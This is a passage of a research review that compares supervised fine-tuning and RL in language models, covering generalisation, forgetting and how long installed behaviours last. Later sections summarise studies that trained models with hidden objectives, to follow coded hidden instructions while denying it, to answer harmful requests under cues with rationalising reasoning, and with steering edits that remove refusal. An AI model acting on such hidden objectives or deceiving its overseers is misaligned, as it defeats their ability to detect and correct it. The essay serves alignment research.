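| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. But the shared checkpoint got 80.8% of the steps right in the text version of navigation, so the largest gap in the table arose mainly because further SFT destroyed an ability the model already had. In the card game, RL raised the score by about three points, and the model still failed on 85% of hands.

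The researchers also changed the model's visual input. RL training on black cards raised success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. RL training on routes in New York raised success on routes around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That test has only 18 routes, so the model completed 11 more after RL and one fewer after SFT.

Part of RL's advantage depended on letting the model submit several answers to the same problem, with feedback from a checker after each. With up to ten attempts, RL improved success in the card game under the new rule by 5.99 points. With a single attempt and the same amount of computation, it improved success by only 0.48 points. SFT used ideal answers with no failed attempts. To check whether this explained the difference, Chu and colleagues ran SFT on examples that included mistakes and the checker's feedback,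 but performance under the new rule still fell.

They conclude that memorisation comes from SFT itself and not from the data. However, these examples still contained only one rule, and Lin and colleagues showed with Sokoban that varying the commands in the training prompts is enough to make SFT models follow new ones. The single-rule experiment therefore shows what happens when SFT continues for a long time on one rule, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

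When the researchers skipped the first SFT stage, every RL run on the card game failed because the base model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker couldn't extract an answer. RL also failed when it started from a checkpoint that had been through far too much SFT and got under 1% of navigation steps right under the new rule.

### How long SFT runs before RL takes over

If too much SFT causes the damage, the comparison with RL depends on when SFT stops. The draft paper *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tracked performance on the text version of the card game throughout training. Success under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, even as the model kept improving under the old rule. RL then restored much of the lost performance.

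| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

The draft gives the recovery as 99% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The Qwen figure is right, although that model had lost only 2.6 points. The Llama recovery calculated from these scores is 75%.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), a fuller paper from an overlapping team, started RL from many points along the SFT run. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) In the Llama model, success under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140. RL improved on the SFT model only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, and it generally didn't beat the earlier peak.

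The researchers attribute these limits to the mix of rewards. Within that range, the SFT model solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the training rule, so RL had both successes and failures to learn from. It had too few successes at earlier checkpoints and too few failures at later ones. RL can therefore repair damage from SFT only while the model still produces a useful mix of correct and incorrect answers.

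In all three of their tasks, Jin, Luan and colleagues found an SFT checkpoint that did better under changed conditions than the final RL model. This is a good reason not to compare RL only with the end of a long SFT run. But the comparison favours SFT, because they used test scores to choose the best SFT checkpoint and took the final checkpoint for RL. They could not have chosen that SFT checkpoint from the training data alone, because the loss on the original task kept falling after the test scores peaked.

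They also tried a more typical recipe, with SFT on Open-R1, a public set of reasoning traces, followed by DAPO (a variant of GRPO) on mathematics problems. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's percentage scores on tests outside mathematics. The first column is for the SFT checkpoint with the best average on these tests.

| Test | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 33.9 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
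| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

Jin, Luan and colleagues summarise results like these as "SFT forgets, RL recovers". The average fits that description, but not all the individual scores do. RL recovered almost none of the lost ability to follow instructions, and it raised two scores to more than four points above the best SFT checkpoint. Those two gains look more like transfer from mathematics than recovery. In a 3-billion-parameter model, RL restored only 36% of the average loss.

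### Directions in the weights

Both papers look for the cause in the weights. Like Zhu and colleagues, they use the singular value decomposition, which separates a matrix's directions from its singular values (how strongly it amplifies each direction). SFT and RL barely changed the singular values. Jin, Luan and colleagues found that a trained model's performance stayed about the same when they put the old singular values back, but changed a great deal when they put the old directions back.

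They conclude that forgetting and recovery coincide with rotations of the weight matrices' singular vectors rather than changes in their singular values. This contrast is less informative than it sounds, because the singular vectors account for nearly all of a matrix's degrees of freedom. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values, so the share is 99.98%. If the singular values hardly change, restoring all the singular vectors nearly restores the old weights, so the model should behave as it did before.

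The same objection applies to an experiment that Jin, Lv and colleagues describe as causal validation. They gave the RL model the directions of the SFT model it started from, which largely amounts to undoing RL. Success under the new rule fell from 16.2% to 10.6% in Llama and from 19.8% to 19.0% in Qwen.

In Llama, restoring the directions in only the first 10 and last 5 layers to their state at the SFT peak recovered performance under the new rule. Restoring them in most of the layers badly damaged performance under the old rule. Performance under the two rules therefore seems to depend on partly different layers in Llama. Qwen's performance under the new rule changed little whichever layers the researchers restored.

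Jin, Luan and colleagues also changed SFT by removing the part of each update that would rotate the strongest directions. In preliminary tests, this preserved more of the model's success under the new rule and kept its success under the old rule about the same. This is better evidence that the directions matter, because the researchers intervened during training instead of swapping weights afterwards.

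In the draft, SFT and RL also rotate each direction by almost the same amount, so this measure doesn't distinguish the methods. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that RL disturbs the strongest directions less than SFT does. The learning rate may explain the disagreement, since the SFT runs in the draft used a rate of 0.000001, as low as the RL rates in other studies. Large angles can also be misleading, because a tiny change in a matrix's weights can rotate two directions a long way if the matrix amplifies them almost equally.

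### From mathematics to other subjects

The card game tests a changed rule within one task. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether training on mathematics helps with other subjects. They first tested more than 20 public reasoning models. Those trained with RL generally kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained with SFT often lost some. But the two groups also differed in base models and training data.

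For a closer comparison, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on the same mathematics questions. The SFT model learned from correct responses by the larger Qwen3-32B in its "thinking" mode, in which it produces long reasoning. The RL model learned through GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
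| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

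SFT on mathematics transferred to other domains, raising the planning score by 58 points, slightly more than RL did, and the science score by 13. Unlike the RL model, however, the SFT model lost abilities that the base model had, such as following instructions. SFT therefore did more than memorise in this model, though the claim that it forgets more than RL is well supported.

As with Shi and colleagues' CommonsenseQA scores, the form of the answers may explain some of the apparent forgetting. HaluEval requires a yes-or-no judgement, so random guessing would score about 50%, but the SFT model scored 2.3%.

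The transferability index that Huan and colleagues use can also mislead. It divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics, so a small gain in mathematics can produce a large index. They trained a second SFT model on shorter responses, written by Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode switched off. On the other reasoning tests, this model's index is 741.5, against 79.6 for the RL model. Its index is so much higher because its gain in mathematics was small, not because it transferred nine times as well.

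Huan and colleagues then projected the models' activations at each layer onto two main directions of variation and measured how far the average position moved from the base model's.

| Training | Shift on mathematics | Shift on non-reasoning tests | Accuracy on non-reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on long reasoning | 19.2 | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| SFT on short responses | 21.4 | 113.7 | 29.0% |
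| RL | 8.5 | 36.9 | 53.2% |

They interpret the smaller shift after RL as a sign that it preserves the model's general structure. On mathematics, the difference is clear. On the non-reasoning tests, where the forgetting occurred, RL and SFT on long reasoning moved the activations almost equally far, yet their accuracy differs by 32 points. The SFT model that moved three times as far was more accurate than the other SFT model. The size of this shift therefore does not explain which abilities survived. (Shi and colleagues tried to identify particular features behind transfer, which is a more specific test.)

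The comparison used the same questions for SFT and RL, but the responses differed. SFT used text from another model, with only one correct response to each question if the researchers followed the usual practice. RL repeatedly sampled responses from the model being trained.

### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much these differences in data matter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured its average score on 12 tests outside mathematics. GRPO sampled eight responses to each problem. For SFT, the researchers varied the number of responses and which model wrote them, using Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B.

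| Training | Number of SFT responses | Average outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 33.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL model's responses | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on 70% RL model, 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's responses | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on 90% RL model, 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |
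| GRPO | – | 43.8 |

Every SFT model trained on one correct response per problem did worse than RL. SFT on the RL model's text caught up when it used as many responses as GRPO had sampled. Hou and colleagues say that the best mixture generalises better than RL, but its lead of 0.6 points is about one standard error and they trained only one model per condition, so the results support a tie. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and GRPO scored 42.5.

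The number of different responses mattered more than the amount of training. When Hou and colleagues repeated a smaller set of responses until the computation was about equal, scores outside mathematics were lower. About 71% of the responses in the largest datasets led to wrong answers, yet adding them to the correct ones helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions still contain useful steps. SFT can't train against these failures as GRPO does, so doing that can't be necessary for this level of performance.

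MMLU-Pro and a variant called MMLU-Pro+ account for much of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, GRPO scored 45.7% and SFT on one Qwen3-14B response per problem scored 1.1%, although guessing among the ten options would score about 10%. On MMLU-Pro+, the scores were 31.8% and 0.8%. As with HaluEval, SFT scores this far below chance suggest that the model often failed to state an answer in the expected form. Without these two tests, SFT on the smaller 70/30 mixture would nearly match GRPO, averaging 44.5 against 44.7, even though the mixture has about one-ninth as many responses as the largest datasets. SFT on the smaller Qwen3-14B set would average 41.7.

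*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also argues against a general rule. According to Hou and colleagues, it found that SFT on long reasoning can improve performance in other domains. The gains depend on how long training lasts, the quality and structure of the data, and how capable the base model is.

### Why more responses might help

Hou and colleagues propose that a larger dataset helps because it covers more ways of solving a problem. They used Qwen3-32B to label the methods in each response and found 138, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. A few methods were very common and many were rare. SFT models trained on more responses used the rare methods more often on new tests.

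A model trained on SFT data from which responses with rare methods had been removed used such methods 455 times on MMLU-Pro, compared with 550 for a model trained on the full range. The number of correct responses with rare methods fell from 108 to 40, so training on these methods seems to affect whether a model uses them successfully. But MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so if the counts cover the whole test, losing 68 correct responses would lower the score by only about half a percentage point.

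A theorem makes the idea precise for a very simple transformer with one attention layer. Each question has $K$ correct answers, and each answer has its own cue in the prompt. The model already maps each cue to its answer, and training only has to adjust where it attends. In the SFT data, each question has one common answer and many rare ones, and answer $k$ makes up a share $p_k$. RL gives every correct answer the same reward.

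Both methods learn to answer the training prompts correctly, with an error of at most $\log K / K$. RL spreads its probability almost evenly over the $K$ answers, while SFT favours the common one. The test prompts then contain the cue for only one answer, so that no other answer is correct. The theorem has three parts:

- After RL, the probability of error is at most of order $K^{-3}$, whichever answer the prompt calls for.
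- After SFT, the same bound holds if every answer in the test had a share of at least $1/\log K$ in the training data.
- If every answer in the test had a share of at most $1/K$, the SFT model is right at most half the time.

The result shows how two models can behave alike in training but differently on new prompts, because one has learned to use every cue and the other mainly the common one. It explains less well why more data helps. The shares for one question must add up to 1, so at most $\log K$ answers can reach the threshold. With 1,000 correct answers, the threshold is about 14.5%, so at most six can reach it. The theorem also depends on shares, not on the number of responses. Drawing ten times as many responses from the same source yields more examples of a rare method, but on average its share stays the same.

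The RL result also depends on the starting point. The model begins with no preference among the correct answers and completes its training in a single large update with the exact gradient. A pretrained model already prefers some methods, and RL without a penalty tends to strengthen those preferences, so in practice RL may not cover all the rare methods.

### Differences that remain with matched data

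With equal numbers of responses and suitable text, SFT and RL reach the same average outside mathematics in both Qwen models. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the RL model wrote at least half of the responses in every SFT dataset that matched RL. With the same number of responses, all written by Qwen3-14B, SFT stayed 7.1 points behind GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points behind on Qwen3-8B-Base. These results show that SFT can copy what RL has found, as Shenfeld and colleagues also saw in their digit network, but they do not show that SFT could have found it alone.

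SFT on the base model's own correct responses would be a fairer test, because it needs no RL model. Hou and colleagues didn't include it, but Chaudhry did, and GRPO still did better on the counting puzzles when both methods had the same number of sampled responses available. This suggests that matching the amount of data isn't enough for SFT to match GRPO if the data come from a model that hasn't yet improved.

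RL also needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Chu and colleagues found that RL stops helping outside that range, as did Jin, Luan and colleagues. With SFT, a model can learn from a demonstrated solution to a problem it never solves itself.

No matched comparison of SFT and RL on changed rules exists yet. Hou and colleagues tested other subjects, not new rules for the same task, and Lin and colleagues varied the commands for SFT but not for RL. An experiment that trained models with each method on the same varied rules could show whether RL still works better on a rule absent from both models' training.

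## Durability under later training

Developers often keep training a model after it has learned a behaviour, perhaps to add a skill or adapt the model to one customer's work. Two models that behave alike before this further training may behave differently after it. Suppose one model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.9999. Under greedy decoding, both always refuse. The logit for refusing exceeds the logit for the alternative by about 2.9 in the first model and 9.2 in the second. If later training reduces that gap by 3 in both, the probability of refusing falls to 49% in the first model and 99.8% in the second.

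How long a behaviour lasts depends on how training installed it and on what the later training does. To test whether SFT or RL installs more durable behaviour, researchers would train the same base model with each, match the two resulting models on the behaviour, and then give both the same further training. To test which method erases more of an existing behaviour, they would continue training a single model with each method on comparable data. Most experiments vary only the original training or only the later training, and none of those below installs the same behaviour separately with SFT and with online RL.

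### Behaviour installed by SFT

Ordinary SFT on unrelated data can erase a behaviour that earlier SFT installed. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) showed this in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* by further training two published versions of Qwen3-32B. Both had learned from Claude Opus responses that reflect a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make the model less self-interested. One had only this SFT, while the other had first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy, a stage called midtraining. They measured how often each version chose murder or exfiltration in simulated scenarios, so a low rate means the behaviour was strongly installed.

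Both versions then received the same SFT on generic instructions, with answers written by the student model. In both, the rate of misbehaviour rose back towards that of the original model. At its worst point, the version trained with SFT alone had lost 88% of the installed effect, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. These figures come from one run per version. The midtrained version had also received more training in total, so either the documents or the extra training could explain why its behaviour lasted longer.

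The first round of SFT had lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy recovered during this later training while the installed behaviour was disappearing, so a developer who tested only the model's abilities would have seen an improvement and missed the loss of the behaviour.

Training on answers to unrelated questions can weaken the new behaviour, probably because of who wrote the answers. SFT makes a model more like the author of its training text, and here the author was apparently Qwen3-32B before it learned the behaviour.

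The same kind of data can also protect a behaviour if added earlier. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed the student's own answers into the alignment data from the start, the model regained most of its lost GPQA accuracy and still rarely misbehaved. When they added these answers only afterwards, accuracy recovered but the behaviour weakened. Presumably the alignment examples, while still in the mix, counteract the pull towards the old model's behaviour. The researchers also report that behaviour installed with such a mixture survived later training better than behaviour installed by alignment SFT alone. Installing it with LoRA or by training all the weights made little difference, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

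Mixing in unrelated data doesn't always make a trained behaviour last. In a preliminary experiment, researchers used SFT to make Llama-3.3-70B follow instructions hidden in coded text and deny doing so. The training data included 430,000 unrelated conversations. The model followed 81.8% of the hidden instructions at first, but only about 8% after further SFT on 500 ordinary examples. A false belief about a real event, installed in a different base model, lasted somewhat better, falling from 77% to 29%.

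One commenter suggested that the losses were so large because another model had written the ordinary examples, so the weights had to change more. That may be partly right, but de la Fuente and Conmy also saw large losses with the student's own text. This fragility also makes it harder to test how easily a hidden behaviour can be found. After training meant to make the 70B model more honest, it disclosed hidden instructions far more often, but mostly when it hadn't followed them.

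### The same later RL from two starting points

*Shared SFT Lessons* used only supervised training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) applied the same later RL to checkpoints taken before and after an earlier stage of RL. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a "constitution" of five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were arbitrary preferences, for six particular cheeses and for America, which are easy to measure because the original model didn't have them.

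The model was trained in three stages. The first used synthetic documents about the constitution. The second was SFT on answers that the original model had written with the constitution in its context. The third was 60 steps of GRPO, with rewards based on another model's judgment of whether each answer followed the constitution.

The researchers then used RL to reward the model for breaking the rule against harm by answering dangerous requests, but only when the requests were worded in a particular style. They ran this RL from the SFT checkpoint and from the checkpoint after constitution RL. The table gives the percentage of new requests in that style that received a seriously harmful answer.

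| Starting model | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8.1 | 82 | 92 |
| Constitution-trained, from either checkpoint | 1.4 or less | 51–71 | 85–91 |

(The ranges cover average rates for three versions of the constitution and both starting points.)

Learning the constitution delayed the harmful behaviour but didn't prevent it, and Khursheed and colleagues found similar rates whether later training started from the SFT checkpoint or the RL checkpoint. The RL checkpoint was the SFT checkpoint after sixty steps of RL towards the constitution, and those steps gave no clear protection beyond what SFT had already given. Because the RL was added to SFT, the comparison doesn't show whether RL alone would produce a more durable behaviour. Both checkpoints also started with rates of harmful behaviour so close to zero that the test couldn't show whether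 the rule was more firmly established in one of them.

Even the delay doesn't seem to come from the rule against harm. A model trained on a constitution without that rule gave harmful answers 58.7% of the time after 60 steps, compared with 55.0% to 64.3% for the models trained with the rule. It had also started below 1%, so all the constitution-trained models began with fewer harmful answers for RL to reinforce than the original model did. This may be why they changed more slowly. However, in another run, where the reward depended on a different cue, the original model began with no harmful answers and still reached 96% after 150 steps.

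The two preferences are a better example of behaviours that look equal and then diverge. After constitution RL, the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. Khursheed and colleagues then trained two of the models with RL on ordinary programming tasks unrelated to the constitution. After this training, one model chose the American company 59.5% of the time and the other 77.0%.

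In a control version of the earlier RL, with harmless requests in place of the disguised harmful ones, the models still chose the listed cheese 90.0% to 99.7% of the time, but the American company only 18.8% to 89.0% of the time. Those ranges include runs that started from the SFT checkpoint, where the preference for America was probably weaker. In the model without the harm rule, that preference was 69.2% after SFT and 98.2% after constitution RL. The programming result doesn't have this problem, because both models started from the end of constitution RL. The same three stages of training can install two behaviours to nearly the same level and leave one much less durable than the other. It is unclear why the cheese preference lasted longer.

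Earlier training can also affect a model's reasoning in ways that the score doesn't show. By step 120, the original model and the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers at nearly equal rates. But in the constitution-trained models, the reasoning before 92% of these answers included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a weapon was small. In the original model the figure was 34%, and the reasoning often contained no justification. The judge that set the reward received only the final answers, so the later RL didn't directly discourage arguing about the rules.

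### When behaviour returns but the weights do not

When a behaviour fades under later training, that training may have undone the original change in the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, using a change whose exact form they knew. They built activation steering into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, rather than applying it while the models ran. One edit made each model refuse harmful requests much less often, and another made its answers shorter.

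They then trained all the weights of each edited model in one of two ways. SFT used OpenOrca, a public set of instructions and responses, for 1,024 steps. PPO used prompts from a public preference dataset and a reward model, for about 420 steps. To measure how much of an edit's effect remained, they calculated its preservation. For refusal, this is

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{trained}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{edited}}}$$

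where $R$ is the share of 100 harmful requests that the model refuses. A value of 1 means that the edit kept its full effect, and 0 means that the model went back to its original behaviour. The formula for brevity uses average response length instead. The table gives refusal rates at each stage and the preservation of brevity, all in per cent.

| Model | Refusal, original → edited | Refusal after SFT | Refusal after PPO | Brevity preserved, SFT / PPO |
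|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 → 8 | 63 | 8 | 100 / 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 1 | 51 | 1 | 118 / 109 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 → 4 | 45 | 3 | 122 / 102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 → 12 | 86 | 14 | 29 / 113 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 → 4 | 62 | 10 | −3 / 96 |
| Average | 90 → 6 | 61 | 7 | 73 / 103 |

On average, the refusal edit kept 31% of its effect after SFT and 98% after PPO. Glass and colleagues caution against attributing this difference to the method, because the datasets and settings also differed, and point to the training data instead. About 0.1% of the OpenOrca responses are refusals, and SFT trained the models to copy those refusals. The preference dataset has a similar share, but PPO used only its prompts, so it could discourage harmful answers only through low rewards, a much sparser signal.

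The update formulas suggest that data and method interact here. SFT makes its largest updates on responses the model rarely gives, so a few written refusals can have a large effect on a model that has stopped refusing. In RL, a model that refuses 6% of harmful requests rarely produces a refusal that could receive a higher reward. Researchers could separate the two influences by varying the number of refusals in the SFT data, which Glass and colleagues did not do.

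Brevity fits the explanation from the data less neatly. The SFT data contain little that explicitly calls for long answers, and the three Llama models stayed brief. But SOLAR went all the way back to its original length, and Qwen went most of the way. (Qwen's answers were short even before the edit, so a change of about ten tokens looks large on this scale.)

Preservation also compares each trained model with the original, although the later training would have changed an unedited model too. PPO shortened the unedited models' answers from an average of 107.8 tokens to 95.9. The edited models' answers were 47.1 tokens shorter than the unedited models' before PPO and 36.5 tokens shorter after both had the same training. On this comparison, the edit kept about 77% of its effect, not 103%. For refusals in SOLAR, the same comparison shows more of the effect surviving. The edited model refused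 62% of requests after SFT, which makes the effect appear completely lost, but the unedited model refused 79% after the same SFT.

Across all 20 runs, later training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights, even where refusal largely returned. The runs in which behaviour recovered most did not clearly reverse more of the edit. Training moved the weights about three times as far along the edited direction as along random ones, but in a pattern that barely restored their original values.

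Glass and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning restored refusal by working around the edit. The small reversal is limited evidence for this, because fine-tuning usually changes weights very little and the edit may have been much larger than anything 1,024 steps could undo. Still, it shows that refusal can return while most of the edit remains in place. The researchers did not trace which components produced the recovered refusals, or test whether steering along the same direction would still suppress them.

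### When every sample earns the same reward

A separate project compared several training methods as ways to remove a behaviour. The researchers describe their paper as a technical report on ongoing work, so it hasn't passed peer review and the figures may change. They used SFT to give models with 3 to 20 billion parameters a hidden objective of choosing whichever answer a cue in the prompt indicated, even if it was wrong. After this training, the models followed the three types of cue, which included a made-up expert opinion, 98% to 100% of the time. The researchers then trained the models to answer correctly despite the cues. The table gives the reduction in cue-following over nine combinations of model and cue.

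| Later training | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83% | 63–95% |
| GRPO and PPO | 13% | 0–98% |
| DPO | 1%, leaving out one case of 68% | 0–4% |

The average for RL is misleading because most runs had no effect and a few worked very well. With one type of cue, GRPO on a Llama model reduced cue-following by 82% with one random seed, by 77% with another, and not at all with a third.

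The failed runs had no signal to learn from, since every advantage in their training logs was zero. When all the responses in a GRPO group follow the cue, they earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the weights don't change. If a model follows the cue with probability 0.999, this will happen in about 99% of groups of eight responses.

The successful runs must have found a few responses that departed from the cue early on, but the researchers couldn't easily have predicted which runs would. They sampled eight responses to each of 30 prompts from two Llama models, one from a seed that later succeeded and one from a seed that failed. At ordinary temperatures, neither model departed from the cue in any response. The same later RL can therefore have opposite effects on two models that behaved identically in testing.

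This also helps explain why Khursheed and colleagues' RL could succeed from a starting rate of zero. Their judge gave graded scores for how fully a response helped, so two responses could earn different rewards even if neither was seriously harmful.

SFT doesn't need exceptions, because its data contain the correct answer. This is an advantage of the method, but it also means SFT had more information than the RL runs, which had to discover the answer by sampling. DPO's chosen responses also contained the correct answers, yet it still failed in eight of nine cases. The researchers attribute this to the loss, which can fall as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows, even while the model remains almost certain to follow the cue.

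The researchers conclude that the algorithm rather than the data determines whether a hidden objective persists. The experiment is too favourable to SFT to support so general a claim. They knew what the objective was and trained on the same kind of questions that had installed it. The 20-billion-parameter model already followed the cues 88% to 98% of the time before it was given the objective, so there was little to install. Every objective was installed by SFT, so the results can't show whether one installed by RL would be harder to remove.

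The researchers also say SFT erased the objective, because the smaller models then followed the cues no more often than models that had never learned it. That comparison measures only behaviour. The weight edits that Glass and colleagues tracked stayed almost intact while refusal returned, so a normal score after retraining doesn't show that the earlier change is gone from the weights.
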